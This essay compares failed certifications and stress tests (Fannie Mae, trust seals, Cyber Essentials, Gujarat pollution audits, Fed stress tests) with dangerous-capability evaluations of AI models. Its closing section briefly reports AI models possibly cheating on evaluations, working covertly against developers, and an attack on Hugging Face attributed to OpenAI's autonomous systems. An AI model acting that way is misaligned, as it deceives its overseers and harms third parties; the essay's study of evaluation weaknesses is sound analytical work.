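Banks may also learn to do well in a test they take repeatedly. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs compared the 2014 test with the next one in 2016. Changes to banks' models reduced projected losses most at the banks where losses would otherwise have risen most, given their loans and the new scenario. The changes had a greater effect at banks that relied more on their own models to set risk weights. Niepmann and Stebunovs describe the changes as realistic, so an examiner looking at a single bank might have found nothing to object to.

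### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed the same stress test for six years and then became insolvent. They buy or guarantee mortgages that lenders have made, and in mid-2008 those mortgages totaled about $5.2 trillion. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), calculated every quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of stress in the housing market.

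By their reported figures, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed in all 24 quarters, usually by a wide margin. Fannie Mae later had to correct its accounts, and the corrected figures showed that it had barely met the requirement in 2003. In 2002, economists writing in a series published by Fannie Mae had concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually provided them with $187.5 billion.

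OFHEO had published its whole method, so *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) was able to rebuild the part that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the business.

In the first test, OFHEO's model was run with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so any error had to come from the model itself. The model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The actual figure was four to five times as high, around 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

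OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, even as borrowers' behaviour changed. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices fell by 11% from their peak, compared with 18% in the real crisis. The scenario's 2% rise in prices over the first two and a half years is harder to defend, because that is when new loans are most likely to go bad.

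Frame and colleagues then calculated when a better test would have required more capital than the legal minimum, which was 0.45% of the loans for this kind of business. With OFHEO's own model and scenario, the requirement for the fixed-rate mortgages rose above that level only in the third quarter of 2008, when the companies were already failing. Updating the model every quarter would have moved that date to the end of 2007. With better information about borrowers and local conditions as well, and the actual fall in house prices, the requirement would already have been 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue.

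Even in this improved test, the companies appeared able to survive the same crash two years earlier with no capital, a result Frame and colleagues find implausible. OFHEO's testing was flawed because it covered only the loans the companies already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so the earlier tests could not have included them.

This resembles the *k* in the worked example, since the companies kept adding risk after each pass. By the third quarter of 2008, expected losses under the improved model were about 5.6% on loans from 2006 and 2007, four times as high as on those from 2004. The companies had loosened their lending standards only modestly, and most of the increase came from falling house prices, so the fourfold figure overstates the risk they chose to add because they kept passing.

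OFHEO had understandable reasons for leaving the model unchanged. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation, so every change required a cumbersome public procedure. Publication also let the companies see which risks the model ignored. And OFHEO depended for its budget on Congress, where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had many supporters.

### Website trust seals

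In the early 2000s, websites could pay a private organisation for a seal that was supposed to reassure visitors about privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one.

Edelman compared the membership lists of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with ratings of about half a million popular sites by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, signed up with a new email address at each one, and installed the programs on offer. The company rated a site as untrustworthy if, for example, it sent large amounts of junk mail or distributed spyware.

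| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address. This makes it less likely that the difference arose just because companies with complicated websites both want seals and have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

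Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when applicants are worse than average because they have the most to gain from a pass. A company that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses may gain far more from a seal than one that everyone already trusts. A certificate is evidence that its holder is trustworthy only if trustworthy companies are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy companies, counting those that never applied. But about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

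TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study and called its own process rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first. This may well be true, and it does not contradict Edelman's result. Suppose that 120 out of 1,000 applicants are untrustworthy. TRUSTe turns away 120 applicants, of whom 72 are untrustworthy, so it catches 60% of them, like the test in the worked example. This leaves:

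48 ÷ 880 = 5.5%

The process would have removed most of the bad applicants, but the sites with seals would still be twice as bad as the rest of the web.

SiteAdvisor also measured some things that TRUSTe had never promised to check. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict the programs that a site offered, or the amount of email it sent as long as people could unsubscribe. Visitors who saw the word "trust" on a seal were unlikely to know that.

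TRUSTe had little reason to be stricter, because it earned fees from the sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

Edelman suggests that such a seal can survive because people are slow to learn. The first members were respectable companies that gave the seal a good name, and worse ones could then profit from it. By his measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover all members, not only the popular sites. The trend is less certain than the comparison for 2006 because he had to judge the early members by their behaviour years later.

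BBBOnLine checked its applicants more thoroughly, and its members seem to have been better than average. Three of its 287 sites were bad, when about seven would be expected, but the difference could be luck. Among the more complicated sites, the estimate suggested that members were worse than average, though that could also be chance. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, few sites applied, and it eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

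This kind of adverse selection cannot explain what happened in the European bank tests, because the banks did not volunteer. The card industry is somewhere in between, because companies need an assessment but choose who does it. If Trustwave had a reputation for leniency, as some of its critics alleged, it may have attracted companies with weaker security, and some of its clients' breaches would reflect which companies hired it as well as the quality of its work.

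### Fewer insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The best evidence linking a security certificate to fewer failures comes from Britain, where the government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common online attacks. A certificate lasts a year and covers five basic measures: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt software updates. For the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical tests.

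The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, commissioned from a consultancy, cites insurance data for 2022. Organisations with a certificate made 80% fewer claims than those with the same cyber insurance policy but no certificate. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, then the minister for cyber security, gave a newer figure of 92% and said this proved that the scheme improved security.

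"Proved" is too strong, because the organisations that choose to get a certificate may have been more careful all along. DSIT acknowledges this possibility, and most certified organisations thought they would have introduced the same measures anyway. The scheme also includes free insurance with some certificates. If those policies are in the data, some holders may have forgotten that they could claim.

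Still, an 80% difference is large. If the certificate had no effect, organisations without one would have to be five times as likely to claim for other reasons, or more than 12 times as likely to explain the 92% figure. Also, 35% of organisations surveyed said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, a motive unrelated to caution. In a 2015 study that DSIT cites, the five measures stopped 99% of the internet vulnerabilities examined, so they could plausibly prevent claims. The scheme seems likely to prevent a good number of attacks, though probably fewer than the insurance figures suggest.

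Tests probably help more by getting bad applicants to fix their faults than by rejecting them. In the worked example, if the six flagged organisations repaired their faults and took the test again, expected harm would still fall from 10 units to 4, and none of them would have to stop operating. European banks did something similar when they raised €50 billion before the 2011 results.

Cyber Essentials covers only common attacks, and the government says organisations facing more advanced or targeted ones need further protection. Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to the news site The Record. Meeting a broader security standard doesn't guarantee the basics. The survey included 53 organisations that met the international standard ISO 27001 but had no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42% of them said they had only some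 of the five measures in place.

The survey also provides a little evidence on whether a pass makes organisations careless. Certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among those that had never been certified. Although 91% of certified organisations said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected, 76% said they had taken precautions beyond the five measures, so the added confidence does not seem to have stopped them from doing more. These figures are self-reported, and worried organisations may have been more likely to apply for a certificate.

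## What the cases share and where they differ

Investigators, courts and legislators left enough records of five passes to compare them directly.

| | Irish banks, 2010 | Dexia, 2011 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2017 | Heartland, 2008 | Target, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner tested | Capital after two bad years | Capital after two bad years | Whether the design met FAA rules | Card systems, against the card standard | Card systems, against the card standard |
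| What the test left out | Loss of funding, government default, Anglo Irish Bank | Loss of funding, collateral calls, unrealised losses on bonds | A false sensor reading together with its alarms | Links between the office and card networks | The contractor's computers and probably the route from its login to the tills |
| Who supplied the data | The banks, with loss rates from the supervisor | Dexia | Boeing | Heartland | Target |
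| Who judged | Central Bank of Ireland and CEBS | National supervisors and the EBA | Boeing's delegated staff and the FAA | Trustwave, which Heartland paid | Trustwave, which Target paid |
| What the pass permitted | Raising no capital beyond the March demands | Raising no new capital | Carrying passengers | Processing cards, with a place on Visa's list | Taking cards |
| Time until failure | Four months | Twelve weeks | Almost 20 months | About a month, with malware already on the office network | About six weeks |
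| Evidence of reliance | Modest rises in share prices | Strong for the bank, the governments and the European Commission | Airlines needed the certificate, and Indonesia used the FAA's work | Visa's public list | Little |

### Which explanation fits which case

Dexia is the clearest example of a danger the test did not cover. The test calculated the bank's capital, but the bank ran out of cash, so even a perfectly accurate calculation would have produced a pass. Bank of Ireland's loss of funding was similar. So was the stolen login at Target, if one accepts that the contractors' system was separate from the card network.

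Heartland looks like another example, but it differs because the card standard covered every system connected to the card network. That included the office network through which the attackers came in, which the assessors had not examined. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a more careful examiner, working under the same rules, would have found the danger. Such an examiner probably would have found it at Heartland but would not have found it at Dexia.

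Examiners sometimes leave a risk out on purpose. In 2010 European supervisors applied price falls only to government bonds in banks' trading books. The Cour des comptes calls this a bias that the supervisors knowingly accepted, and says it greatly reduced the estimate of Dexia's risk.

At Boeing and AIB, the examiners looked at the right danger but relied on a wrong assumption. Boeing assumed that pilots would stop an unwanted stabiliser movement within seconds, and the Irish supervisor assumed that the first batch of property loans was representative. Both could have tested their assumptions fairly cheaply. The 2011 review of Irish loans cost perhaps €20 million or €30 million and led to a demand for €24 billion of capital. Boeing would have needed to test more pilots in a simulator with the alarms switched on.

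A wrong assumption and a narrow scope can be hard to tell apart. By leaving out liquidity, the EBA in effect assumed that all of Dexia's lenders would renew their loans. Because the method contained no figure for the share of lenders who leave, nobody could change that assumption and rerun the calculation, as they could have with an explicit one.

Defenders of the tests most often blamed later changes, as the European Commission did for Dexia and the card industry did for breached companies. This explanation fits Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac well, since more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, and it also fits Target's unanswered alerts. It doesn't fit AIB, whose losses were already in its loan book, or Heartland, where malware entered the company's systems before the assessors arrived. Dexia is a mixed case, because interest rates fell after the test but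 its funding trouble had already begun in March. On the 737 MAX, Boeing strengthened MCAS a year before certification, which left the FAA time to review it again.

In all five cases, the examined party supplied most of the evidence. This cannot explain the failures by itself, because the same was true of the many banks, manufacturers and payment firms that passed and stayed out of trouble. Relying on the examined party's evidence clearly did harm at Boeing, whose safety papers described the weaker version of MCAS, and at Heartland, which told its assessors about a vulnerability but not about the malware. It does not explain AIB's case well, because the supervisor insisted on higher loss rates than the banks wanted. Dexia's high score came largely from official rules on risk weights and unrealised losses.

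Sometimes the examiner had a strong reason to avoid failing a bank. The Irish central bank chose a smaller capital demand in March 2010 partly because a larger one might have ruined the government's credit. Acharya and colleagues argue that European regulators had a similar problem in 2011 and, without a clear plan to recapitalise banks, "could not afford to make banks fail".

That does not explain why Dexia passed, since its ratio was more than twice the pass mark. It also does not fit the 737 MAX, because most of the FAA staff who approved MCAS did not know there was anything to reject. Trustwave had a smaller version of the problem, because a client that failed could hire another assessor the following year.

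### Bad tests and misplaced trust

A pass can mislead because the test was bad, or because people took a fair test as evidence of something it did not cover. The AIB, MCAS and Heartland examinations were bad by their own standards, because each was supposed to catch the weakness that caused the trouble and did not.

Dexia is the best example of misplaced trust, because the bank, the governments and the Commission drew confidence from tests that did not cover its funding. They were not entirely to blame, though, because the 2011 test ignored unrealised losses that would have put Dexia below the pass mark.

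There is much less evidence of reliance elsewhere. The Irish banks' shares rose a few per cent for a day. Investors doubted the 2011 test almost at once. Acharya and colleagues cite a Financial Times article, published three days after the results, about how indecision had undermined the European tests. Visa used its list to invite shops and banks to trust Heartland's assessment, but it is unclear how many looked at the list.

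Blaming people for relying too much on a pass only makes sense if they had better information. Dexia's lenders could read in its accounts how much short-term money it owed, but 737 MAX passengers could not inspect the flight-control software. Neither could most airlines, which didn't know that MCAS existed. When outsiders have no other information, warning them about the limits of the test does little to help, so the test has to improve.

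### An experiment with pollution auditors

The five cases cannot show how much it matters who pays the examiner, because there is no comparison group. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that had one. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly varied how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

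Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of plant in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hired and paid themselves. Auditors visited each plant three times a year and measured pollutants in its air and waste water. On paper, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

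Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
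- They paid the auditor from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

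The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

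Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under one system with its work under the other. The new system therefore made the same auditors more honest and did not just attract better ones.

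Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. Honest testing would have achieved much less if nobody had acted on the results.

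The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot separate their effects. The higher fee alone probably would not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the audit properly cost about 26,000 rupees more, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have made more money by taking the new fee and continuing to invent readings, so the repeat measurements were probably essential. The old safeguards, which included limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a certificate, had not prevented widespread false reporting.

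The card industry is the case most like Gujarat, because companies choose their assessors and the assessors can compete by being quick and cheap. If the card networks assigned assessors, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat a fifth of the work, they would probably get fewer careless reports. They would also learn how often assessors miss problems at companies that never suffer a breach, which nobody knows now. It is hard to predict how much the reports would improve, because checking a network takes much more judgement than measuring waste water.

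Random assignment would have a serious drawback for aircraft, because few people outside Boeing know enough about a new flight-control system to judge it, and an engineer from elsewhere might need months to learn. The FAA could still redo a random sample of delegated findings from scratch.

Repeating a check mainly catches lies and carelessness. In Gujarat, a second engineer could take the same reading and get the right answer. But a second engineer reviewing the MCAS analysis would have agreed with the first if both assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

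### Money committed before the test

The American stress test of 2009 is the best example of a test in which supervisors could safely fail banks, because the government had promised capital in advance. The scenario assumed a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected, with another severe fall in house prices. Ten companies fell short, and the supervisors gave them six months to raise the missing $75 billion.

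Nine of the ten banks raised the capital privately. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that many people had doubted the test would be severe or open enough. After the results, bank shares recovered, and the cost of insuring large banks' debt against default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. Barr is now a Federal Reserve governor and worked at the Treasury in 2009, so he has some stake in the test's reputation, but the capital the banks raised is a matter of record.

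Having public money ready probably made it less necessary to understate capital shortfalls, because supervisors could announce a large one without threatening any bank's survival. Investors had more reason to believe the figure, and the banks could then sell shares.

The test helped, but so did government guarantees of bank borrowing, heavy lending by the Federal Reserve, and the economic recovery that began in July. With one test and no comparison group, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the announcement of the results. Bank lending recovered more slowly than share prices.

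The promise also has to be believable. Ireland had guaranteed its banks' debts since 2008, but by the autumn of 2010 investors doubted that it could pay. Once the rescue programme had set money aside, the Irish central bank ran a much harsher test. A bank that expects public capital after failing a test may have less reason to be careful, but nine of the ten American companies avoided taking it, which suggests that they did not find it attractive.

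Aircraft certification has no obvious equivalent. If regulators had rejected MCAS in 2016, Boeing would have had to redesign it, which would probably have caused a delay, and no public fund covers a manufacturer's delay.

### Working backwards from failure

A reverse stress test works backwards from failure to find a breaking point instead of giving a pass. People then have to judge how far away that point is.

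AIB's published results from July 2010 are enough for a rough version. The bank expected to lose €9,829 million on loans in the adverse scenario, and it passed by €352 million. Ignoring tax, the increase in loan losses that would have used up the margin is:

352 ÷ 9,829 = 3.6%

The supervisor had valued only a small part of the property loans, so it could hardly claim to know the losses precisely. The announced result, a pass with no further capital needed, did not show how little room for error there was.

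One can do the same for MCAS with the FAA's estimate from December 2018. If one pilot in 100 failed to respond properly and each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the estimate implied a crash about every 29 million flight hours. For the design to meet the customary limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the share of pilots who fail could be no higher than:

1% × 29 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.029%

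That is about one pilot in 3,400. It is hard to believe anyone could have been so confident about pilots who had never heard of the system, especially after one of two test pilots took more than ten seconds to react.

The size of the shock needed to make Dexia fail depends on how failure is defined. Its Greek, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government bonds would have had to lose about 35% of their value for it to fall below the pass mark, a margin that would have reassured most people in July 2011. But according to Dexia's own crisis scenarios, a rating downgrade was enough to leave it unable to pay the next week's debts.

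All three calculations benefit from hindsight, because the failure is already known. In advance, a company has to think of the right failure to test, and its managers can dismiss a breaking point as too unlikely to matter, so reverse tests seem most useful as an addition to a fixed scenario. They are poorly suited to deciding who may proceed, since every organisation has a breaking point and somebody still has to decide which breaking points are acceptable.

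### When a pass should expire

A card assessment is valid for a year, but at Heartland the thieves reached the card network about a month after the final report. Testing more often does not necessarily help. OFHEO tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac every three months but never updated its model, so each passing result repeated the same mistake.

A rule that voids an earlier assessment when the system changes would address the MCAS failure more directly. It would have required Boeing to redo its failure analysis, including the effects of a false sensor reading, after increasing the software's authority.

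Deciding which changes should require a new examination is difficult. Aircraft under development and company networks change constantly, and repeating the whole examination each time would be too expensive. If the organization being examined decides, it will be tempted to call most changes minor. A numerical trigger, such as any increase in how far software can move a control surface, would leave less room for argument but would miss types of change that nobody had thought to include.

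For banks, important changes often happen outside the bank. When Moody's warned in March 2011 that it might downgrade Dexia, the bank's loans were the same as the day before, but its lenders became less willing to renew its funding. A stress test pass that expired after such a warning would have been more informative, though announcing the expiry could itself have scared lenders away.

### Secret or published models

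Examiners also have to decide how much to reveal about the test. The Federal Reserve has just moved much closer to publishing its own, after a dispute with the banks it tests.

Since 2020, the American test has set a separate requirement for each large bank, called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = fall in the capital ratio under stress + one year of planned dividends

If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the scenario and its planned dividends equal 0.6% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.6%, above the 2.5% minimum. Every tenth of a point in the Fed's loss estimates can therefore cost a bank money. In December 2024, the banks' trade associations sued for more say over the models and scenarios.

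The Fed announced changes to its stress test the same month. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) covers 21 models, for which the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients. From then on, it would seek comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. It expected publication to make the test fairer, draw useful criticism from academics and analysts, help banks plan, and let investors better judge a bank's risks.

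Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, voted against the Fed's proposal to publish details of its stress test and gave ten objections. He expected banks to shift towards assets whose risks the models underestimate. He also expected them to complain about every feature that raised their requirements but not about those that were too lenient, so that each round of comments would weaken the test. He also objected that the Fed could not take the details back once it had published them.

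Some evidence supports the worry about gaming. In his September speech, Barr described how some banks bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s. These short-term contracts paid out in a deep recession like the one in the test, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but offered little actual protection, because renewing them in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive. The Fed had not yet published its full models at the time, but this secrecy did not prevent the gaming, which eventually stopped because supervisors noticed it.

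OFHEO's test is the main historical example of model disclosure. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) describes it as "fully disclosed". Publishing the model slowed every update, and in six years no outside criticism led OFHEO to correct it. This casts doubt on the Fed's hope that disclosure will bring useful comments.

Barr and the Fed also disagreed about how lenient the new models are. Barr calculated that the new models for loan losses, market losses and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a new revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on banks' own estimates of fees and other income, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. In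 the 2011 European test, the loss estimates were fairly good but the revenue forecasts probably were not, which supports his doubt.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because this left requirements at "outdated levels". Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since the 2020 reform. New buffers would therefore probably have been lower on average, so the freeze may have kept requirements higher in this case.

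Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one. The rules closely follow the proposal, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This should make a hedge against one particular shock less useful. The Fed also asked for more comments on how to model fees and other income.

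From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's last two results, which it expects to reduce yearly swings in the requirements by about half. That is the reduction you would calculate if one year's result were unrelated to the next. Averaging is sensible if the swings are mostly noise. But if a bank is really getting worse, and its projected fall in capital grows from three points to five, the average is only four, so the full increase in the requirement comes a year late.

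The Fed proposed to test banks' balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December, which may limit the gaming. It published its draft scenarios for 2026 in October, and if it keeps to that timing, banks will no longer be able to rearrange their loans after seeing the scenario. They will still know the models, though, and can at any time of year choose assets that do well under them.

Barr would rather separate the test from capital requirements, raise the fixed requirements to compensate, and run several scenarios without publishing the models. Banks would then have much less reason to game the results. He acknowledges that requirements would reflect each bank's own risks less closely. Supervisors would also have to use their own judgement to act on a bad result, and the authorities that knew about Dexia's funding problems in spring 2011 failed to solve them.

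## Dangerous-capability tests before AI models are released

No American agency issues a type certificate for an AI model. The company that built the model mostly decides for itself whether to release it, partly on the basis of dangerous-capability evaluations. The company sets a threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the company concludes that it hasn't, the model can be released with lighter safeguards than a more dangerous one would need.

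Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known kinds, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, describes CB-2 as the risk that a well-resourced team could use a model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the definitions, the concern is weapons that could cause a catastrophe worse than any in history.

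Anyone could check whether Dexia's capital ratio was above 5%, but no single measurement shows that a model can stand in for a leading scientist. The company has to collect many results and weigh them. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes this process in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks it leads to good decisions most of the time.

The company also chooses the threshold and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. Bank supervisors also changed their pass mark between 2010 and 2011, but Dexia could not set its own.

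A model that stays below a threshold may still get extra safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to have reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and added safeguards in response to both findings.

### How weak elicitation hides a capability

A model's score depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most it can do. They can write better instructions, give the model software tools, let it try many times, or train it further for the task. If they do too little of this, they may get a false negative, in which the model fails a task that someone more persistent could later get it to do.

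Suppose that a dangerous task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. With the testers' basic tools, it completes each step with a probability of 80%. With better tools, it could check its work, and the probability would rise to 95%. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing the whole task are:

0.80^10 = 11%

0.95^10 = 60%

If the threshold is a 50% success rate, the model passes the first test easily but exceeds the threshold in the second. A modest improvement at each step greatly increases the success rate on a long task.

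A test can also miss a capability because it allows too few attempts. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will probably fail all ten attempts in a short test. Someone who tries 500 times will almost certainly succeed at least once, although the success may be of little use if they can't recognise the right answer. Trying many times is much harder in biology than in hacking, because checking each answer can take weeks of laboratory work.

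TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had less time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 than it had been given for an earlier model. METR expected o3 to score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities. A year earlier, METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with a simple agent, a program that lets a model work through a task in steps. The commentary *GPT-4o System Card* said it was unclear whether much more powerful prompting or tools were possible.

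Provided the model did not cheat, a high score is better evidence that it has a dangerous capability than a low score is that it lacks one. A low score may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. The developer usually knows best how to get good work out of its own model, but it also has the least to gain from finding a dangerous capability just before a release.

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

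Anthropic released its latest model in two versions on 9 November 2026. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos is the same model with more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

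Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card, where Anthropic reports its tests. Participants used the model on one scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths. These were presumably safer stand-ins for work on weapons. Experts then scored the participants' reports.

The graders estimated that the reports produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for those produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. If participants had 16 hours, or two working days, in both exercises, the speed-up rose from about four times to more than seven. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

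But no report had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, even though a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the best one. The model cited superficially relevant literature and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

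The two main figures support different conclusions. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement, which seems right for feasibility but not for speed, since the estimated time needed without the model rose by almost 80%. Anthropic evidently gave more weight to feasibility, which is sensible because producing a weapon design faster is of little use if the design would not work. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

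The teams also reported significant operational problems, some caused by the software around the model rather than by limits in its abilities. Better software might have raised their scores, so the exercise may have understated what the model can do.

Mowshowitz worries more about a sudden jump in capabilities. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance. If the jump came from a new model, the usual tests would probably reveal it before release. They would be much less useful if someone found a better way to use a model already released, because the earlier result would then be out of date. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities could change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models, which are models that pursue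 goals their developers did not intend.

Frequent retesting would help, but *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's dependence on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was a task in designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. A company can repeat an automated test whenever it changes a model or its tools, but recruiting experts for a two-day exercise and having other experts grade their reports takes much longer.

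### Do the older causes of failure apply?

Dexia failed because of a risk its test did not cover, and AI developers have had a similar problem. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. But employees and automated systems may use a model inside the company for months before it is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during this period, and that these risks depend partly on the company's monitoring and procedures.

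NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) attributes a recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face to OpenAI's autonomous systems. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, gives the attack as an example of a problem that a test of the final model could not have caught, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but a test that begins after an incident cannot prevent it.

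A wrong assumption is harder to demonstrate in the AI tests because no known catastrophe has exposed one, but outside reviewers have found weak arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right, but Boeing's assumption about pilots went unchallenged for years partly because it also sounded reasonable.

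Companies also change their safeguards after the tests. In August 2026, after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to stop it from refusing harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work such as virology and toxicology that could also help make weapons. If nearly all the blocked requests were harmless, the change made the model only slightly less safe. It resembles the change to MCAS only if the safety case depended on the old blocks and nobody redid that case.

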